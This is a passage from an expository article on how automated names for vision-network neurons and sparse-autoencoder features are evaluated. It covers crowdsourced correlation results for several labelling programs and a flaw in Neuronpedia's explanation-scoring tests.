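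These findings weaken many published results. Bau and colleagues checked their labels by asking people whether a name fit the most strongly activating images, which measures only recall. Tests with generated pictures have the opposite bias. They include only pictures of the proposed concept and some controls, so they can't show what else excites the neuron. An activation rate is a form of precision. The name "clock" would probably score well on it for 3b:379, because nearly every picture of a round clock contains a suitable curve.

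Zaigrajew and colleagues recognise this problem with CoSy, and also that LINE might benefit from using the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They then measured correlation, which passes the tests, on real photographs, using SigLIP to judge whether each name fitted. LINE's large lead on generated pictures shrank to a small one here, with an average of only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for DnD and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect.

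### What people found when they checked the names

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a large crowdsourced study of neuron names in 2025, using correlation over all images in the ImageNet validation set. They chose 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, and had five programs name each one. Two workers on Mechanical Turk then judged whether each name fitted each of 90 images.

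A random sample of 90 images might have contained no examples of a rare concept, so the researchers favoured images that strongly activated the neuron and, according to SigLIP, probably contained the concept. They then weighted the images to correct for this selection. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counted one twentieth as much.

They also had to allow for the workers' error rate of 13%, which does the most harm when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in 1% of images and two workers both say that they see it, the probability that they are right is

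(0.87² · 0.01) / (0.87² · 0.01 + 0.13² · 0.99) ≈ 0.31

Two votes in favour are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and the researchers used this probability instead of counting votes. Together, the two methods cut the cost of 1,000 names by a factor of about 150, to $720.

The average correlations between names and activations were low for every program:

| Program | How it chooses a name | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
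|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | best prediction over the whole range of activations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | word that best fits the most activating images | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| DnD | written summary of activating crops | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| INVERT | ImageNet label with the highest AUC | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | description after a series of experiments | 0.12 | 0.09 |

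The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Linear Explanations led in both networks, and also when the researchers used SigLIP's estimates instead of the flat 1%. They think it did well because it was the only program designed to predict both weak and strong activations. The two programs that rely on large language models described some neurons very accurately, but their descriptions were often too specific and varied more in quality.

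Even a correlation of 0.18 means that a name accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Workers' errors lower the correlation, as does describing a polysemantic neuron with only one concept. With SigLIP as the judge, explanations of ResNet-50 neurons that used four or five concepts from existing labels reached a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.18 for a single concept.

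Scores are hard to compare between studies. For CLIP-Dissect in ResNet-50, the SigLIP-based correlation was 0.19 in this study and 0.033 in the one by Zaigrajew and colleagues. The gap probably reflects differences in test setup, so rankings within a study are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

The study doesn't show which program would name curve neurons best. Late layers respond mostly to objects, which ImageNet's labels and common words describe well. The researchers suggest that programs based on Broden might do better in earlier layers. Ji and colleagues also studied only a layer near the output, and Zaigrajew and colleagues focused on deep layers.

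These scores also don't show what role a neuron plays in the network. Oikarinen and colleagues say they study the relation between the input and the activation, and leave the relation between the activation and the network's answer to other methods.

### Scores that don't depend on the name

A recent result from language models suggests another check. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features from sparse autoencoders. In these tests, a language model reads the explanation of a feature and a series of short texts with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. Cases where the correct answer is yes, because the marked words activated the feature, make up half of the calculation, and cases where it is no make up the other half.

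The program that built the tests had marked an average of 1.9 words or word fragments in the first kind of text and 3.6 in the second. A simple rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the second kind, was right 97% of the time when both kinds of text counted equally. The language models that had read the explanations were right 84% of the time. A high score on this test is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate, because the rule scored higher without using the explanation.

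Chen doesn't claim that every such score is meaningless. When a model predicted activations on ordinary text, without the marks, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations. The correlation fell to 0.01 when the model received explanations of other features. This difference is good evidence that the explanations contain real information. Chen also found no proof that the flawed tests had ranked features in the wrong order.

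The ten curve neurons would allow a stricter version of this control. A researcher could take patches for the neuron that prefers upward curves and score both its own name, "upward curve", and the name of the neuron that prefers downward curves. Both names mention curves, so any difference in the scores would come from the orientation. If a program's names scored about equally well after such a swap, they would describe the family but not distinguish the neurons within it.
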